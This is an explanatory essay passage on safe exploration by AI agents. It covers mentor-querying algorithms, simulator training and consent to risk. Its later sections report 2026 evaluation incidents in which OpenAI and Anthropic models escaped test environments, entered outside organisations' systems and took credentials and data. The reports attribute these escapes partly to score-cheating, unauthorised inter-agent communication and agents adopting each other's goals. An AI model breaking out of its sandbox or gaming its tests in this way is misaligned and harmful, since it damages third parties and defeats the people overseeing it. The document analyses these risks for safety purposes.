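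The agent therefore needs a way to apply an answer in more than one situation. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation", which means that advice from one situation remains nearly as good in similar ones:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here x is the current situation, x′ is an earlier one, π gives the mentor's action, and μ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. The smaller L is, the more the current situation can differ from the earlier one while the agent still safely reuses the mentor's advice.

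They also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn from examples. If the class is simple only in a weaker sense, they also require that the situations not be too concentrated in a few places.

The agent keeps a set of possible policies and gives more weight to those that agree with the mentor's answers. At each step, it uses them to propose an action, then looks for the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor recommended that action. If the match is close enough, it takes the action. Otherwise it asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to check its policies.

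A taxi might propose to brake normally on a damp road at 1°C. If the closest case in which its mentor braked normally was at 12°C, the taxi asks the mentor. This prevents most serious mistakes, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor's advice for a similar situation supports the action.

Plaut and colleagues proved that the agent's total extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, approaches zero as the planned number of steps T grows. This is much stronger than a guarantee of falling average risk, which would still allow the total to grow. The share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help also approaches zero.

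An agent that avoids catastrophe still has to do its job. The 2025 article extends the guarantee to reward by proving that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, even when mistakes are permanent and nobody resets the agent. The proof counts drifting into worse situations than the mentor would reach as a kind of catastrophe, so avoiding catastrophe also keeps the agent's average reward close to the mentor's.

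The number of questions grows in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of features that describe a situation, such as speed, temperature and slope. The table gives values for T = one million steps without the formula's constants, so it shows how the number grows, not how many questions a real agent would ask.

| Features (n) | Questions in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
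| 2 | 100,000 |
| 5 | 316,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |

With one feature, the agent would need to run 10,000 times as long to ask a tenth as often. With ten features, it would need to run 10²² times as long. Plaut and colleagues describe the numbers as "only barely sublinear" when there are many features, and suggest that starting with recorded data could reduce them. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use.

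The agent must also measure similarity perfectly. Temperatures of 1°C and −1°C are numerically close, but a damp road may be icy at −1°C, so a suitable description of the situation would place them far apart. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that reliably detecting unfamiliar situations is still a major open problem. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) provides a set of practical test problems in which the agent trains without contact with the expert, then has to judge in changed surroundings when to act alone and when to hand over control.

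Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee that is more likely to let its mentor act when it expects to learn more from doing so. They proved that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero. It can also outperform the mentor, since it plans for itself when it isn't deferring. But it is an idealised design that has to consider every computable world.

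Cohen and colleagues think that if the mentor can recognise dangerous actions, it is better for the mentor simply to block them. But a mentor may avoid some disasters without recognising them, because causing them would take a complicated series of actions that nobody would normally try. In those cases, letting the mentor explore is safer than letting the agent explore and hoping the mentor will object.

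### Moving the danger into a simulator

An agent can crash in a simulator as often as necessary, but what it learns there may not hold in the real world. The skills that Zhang and colleagues' robot agent learned in simulation raised its success rate by about nine percentage points, both in simulated tests and on a real robot. This is encouraging, but the real robot succeeded only seven more times, which could be partly luck.

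That result doesn't show that rare failures transfer as well as ordinary successes. Liu and colleagues checked a rare failure and found that their simulated drivers crashed about as often as real ones in Michigan. But a simulator could match the overall crash rate and still get some kinds of crash wrong, and the tests excluded bad weather.

Ice is difficult because a small error in the friction coefficient changes the stopping distance so much. The designer can vary the coefficient during training so that the taxi learns to cope with a range of values. But a taxi that must stop within 20 metres on any surface with a coefficient from 0.1 to 0.5 can drive no faster than 23 km/h, even on roads where it could safely do 50. It needs some real measurements to know when it can go faster.

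An agent can also improve a cautious policy by learning from its mistakes in a simulator before real trials begin. In Wendl and colleagues' simulated tests, a policy learned with the wrong physics was still safe enough to fall back on. Plaut and colleagues argue that training in controlled settings isn't enough, because a sufficiently general agent will meet new situations once it leaves them.

### When tests reached other people's systems

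Developers test software agents in closed environments, but the agents can sometimes get out. In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well its models could exploit software flaws. OpenAI used fewer safeguards than in its public products so that it could measure the models' full ability. The models got out of the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

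According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models harmed Hugging Face by running code on dozens of its servers, obtaining a limited amount of private data and taking login credentials. Some also copied private test data into a public dataset. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face knew AI agents were responsible but at first didn't know whose model was behind them.

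OpenAI lists the causes as cheating to get a higher score, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It doesn't name exploration. Before the incident, its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other during the incident.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models entered the systems of three organisations during six of these runs. The models were attempting "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they had to break into a fictional target to find hidden information. They obtained credentials from all three organisations and reached several hundred rows of one organisation's data. Harmful code from one run also executed on 15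 real systems.

The instructions said the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left them connected. Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also blamed recklessness in pursuing a narrow task and motivated reasoning, since the models may have explained away signs that the targets were real.

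Anthropic doesn't list exploration as a cause either, though it says such tests reward "persistence and creativity in probing their surroundings". The agents were trying to complete tasks that people had set, not proposing experiments to find their own weaknesses. The incidents are therefore weak evidence about problem generators, but they show a danger in impossible tasks, which earlier sections treated mainly as wasted practice. An agent that can't complete a task may look for a way around it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable and to state which systems are off limits. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for reporting a broken task or stopping safely.

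The incidents were also rare enough for a small trial to miss. They occurred in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If each run carried that risk independently, 100 runs would have a 0.4% chance of revealing the problem.

Behaviour in a test may not match behaviour in ordinary use. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise the surrounding systems during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when the model had the same instructions and supporting software as in ChatGPT.

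### Who bears the risk of an experiment?

When LEX tried a bad step in calculus, it harmed nobody else, but a taxi that brakes hard on a public road also puts other people at risk. Moldovan and Abbeel's rule doesn't protect them unless the designer adds a separate limit, because a taxi could hit someone and still get home.

An experiment can look worthwhile only because the agent's standard leaves out other people's losses. In the earlier icy-road example, the test has a 10% chance of causing a skid if the road is icy, and its net value for a single trip is 0.3. That value counts only the taxi owner's loss of 100 from a skid. If a pedestrian also loses 100, the expected loss rises by 0.3 (the probability of ice) × 0.10 × 100 = 3, and the net value falls to −2.7.

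Even when the total benefit is positive, the people at risk may not be the ones who gain.

| Experiment | Who gains | Who else may suffer | Can they agree beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking on a closed track | The operator and later passengers | Test staff | Yes |
| Braking with passengers on board | The operator and later passengers | Passengers and people nearby | Passengers can |
| Braking an empty taxi on a public road | The operator and later passengers | People nearby | Rarely |
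| Testing a software agent in a closed environment that fails | The developer and later users | Outside organisations | Not if nobody foresees the failure |

In the General Motors design described earlier, the car preferably runs tests without passengers. This protects the operator's customers but not a cyclist behind the car. Testing on a closed track protects both but covers fewer real roads.

Hugging Face and the three organisations in Anthropic's review had no chance to refuse to take part. People who don't know about an experiment also can't take precautions or ask for compensation. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed the intrusions until it told them, and the earliest incidents had happened about three months earlier.
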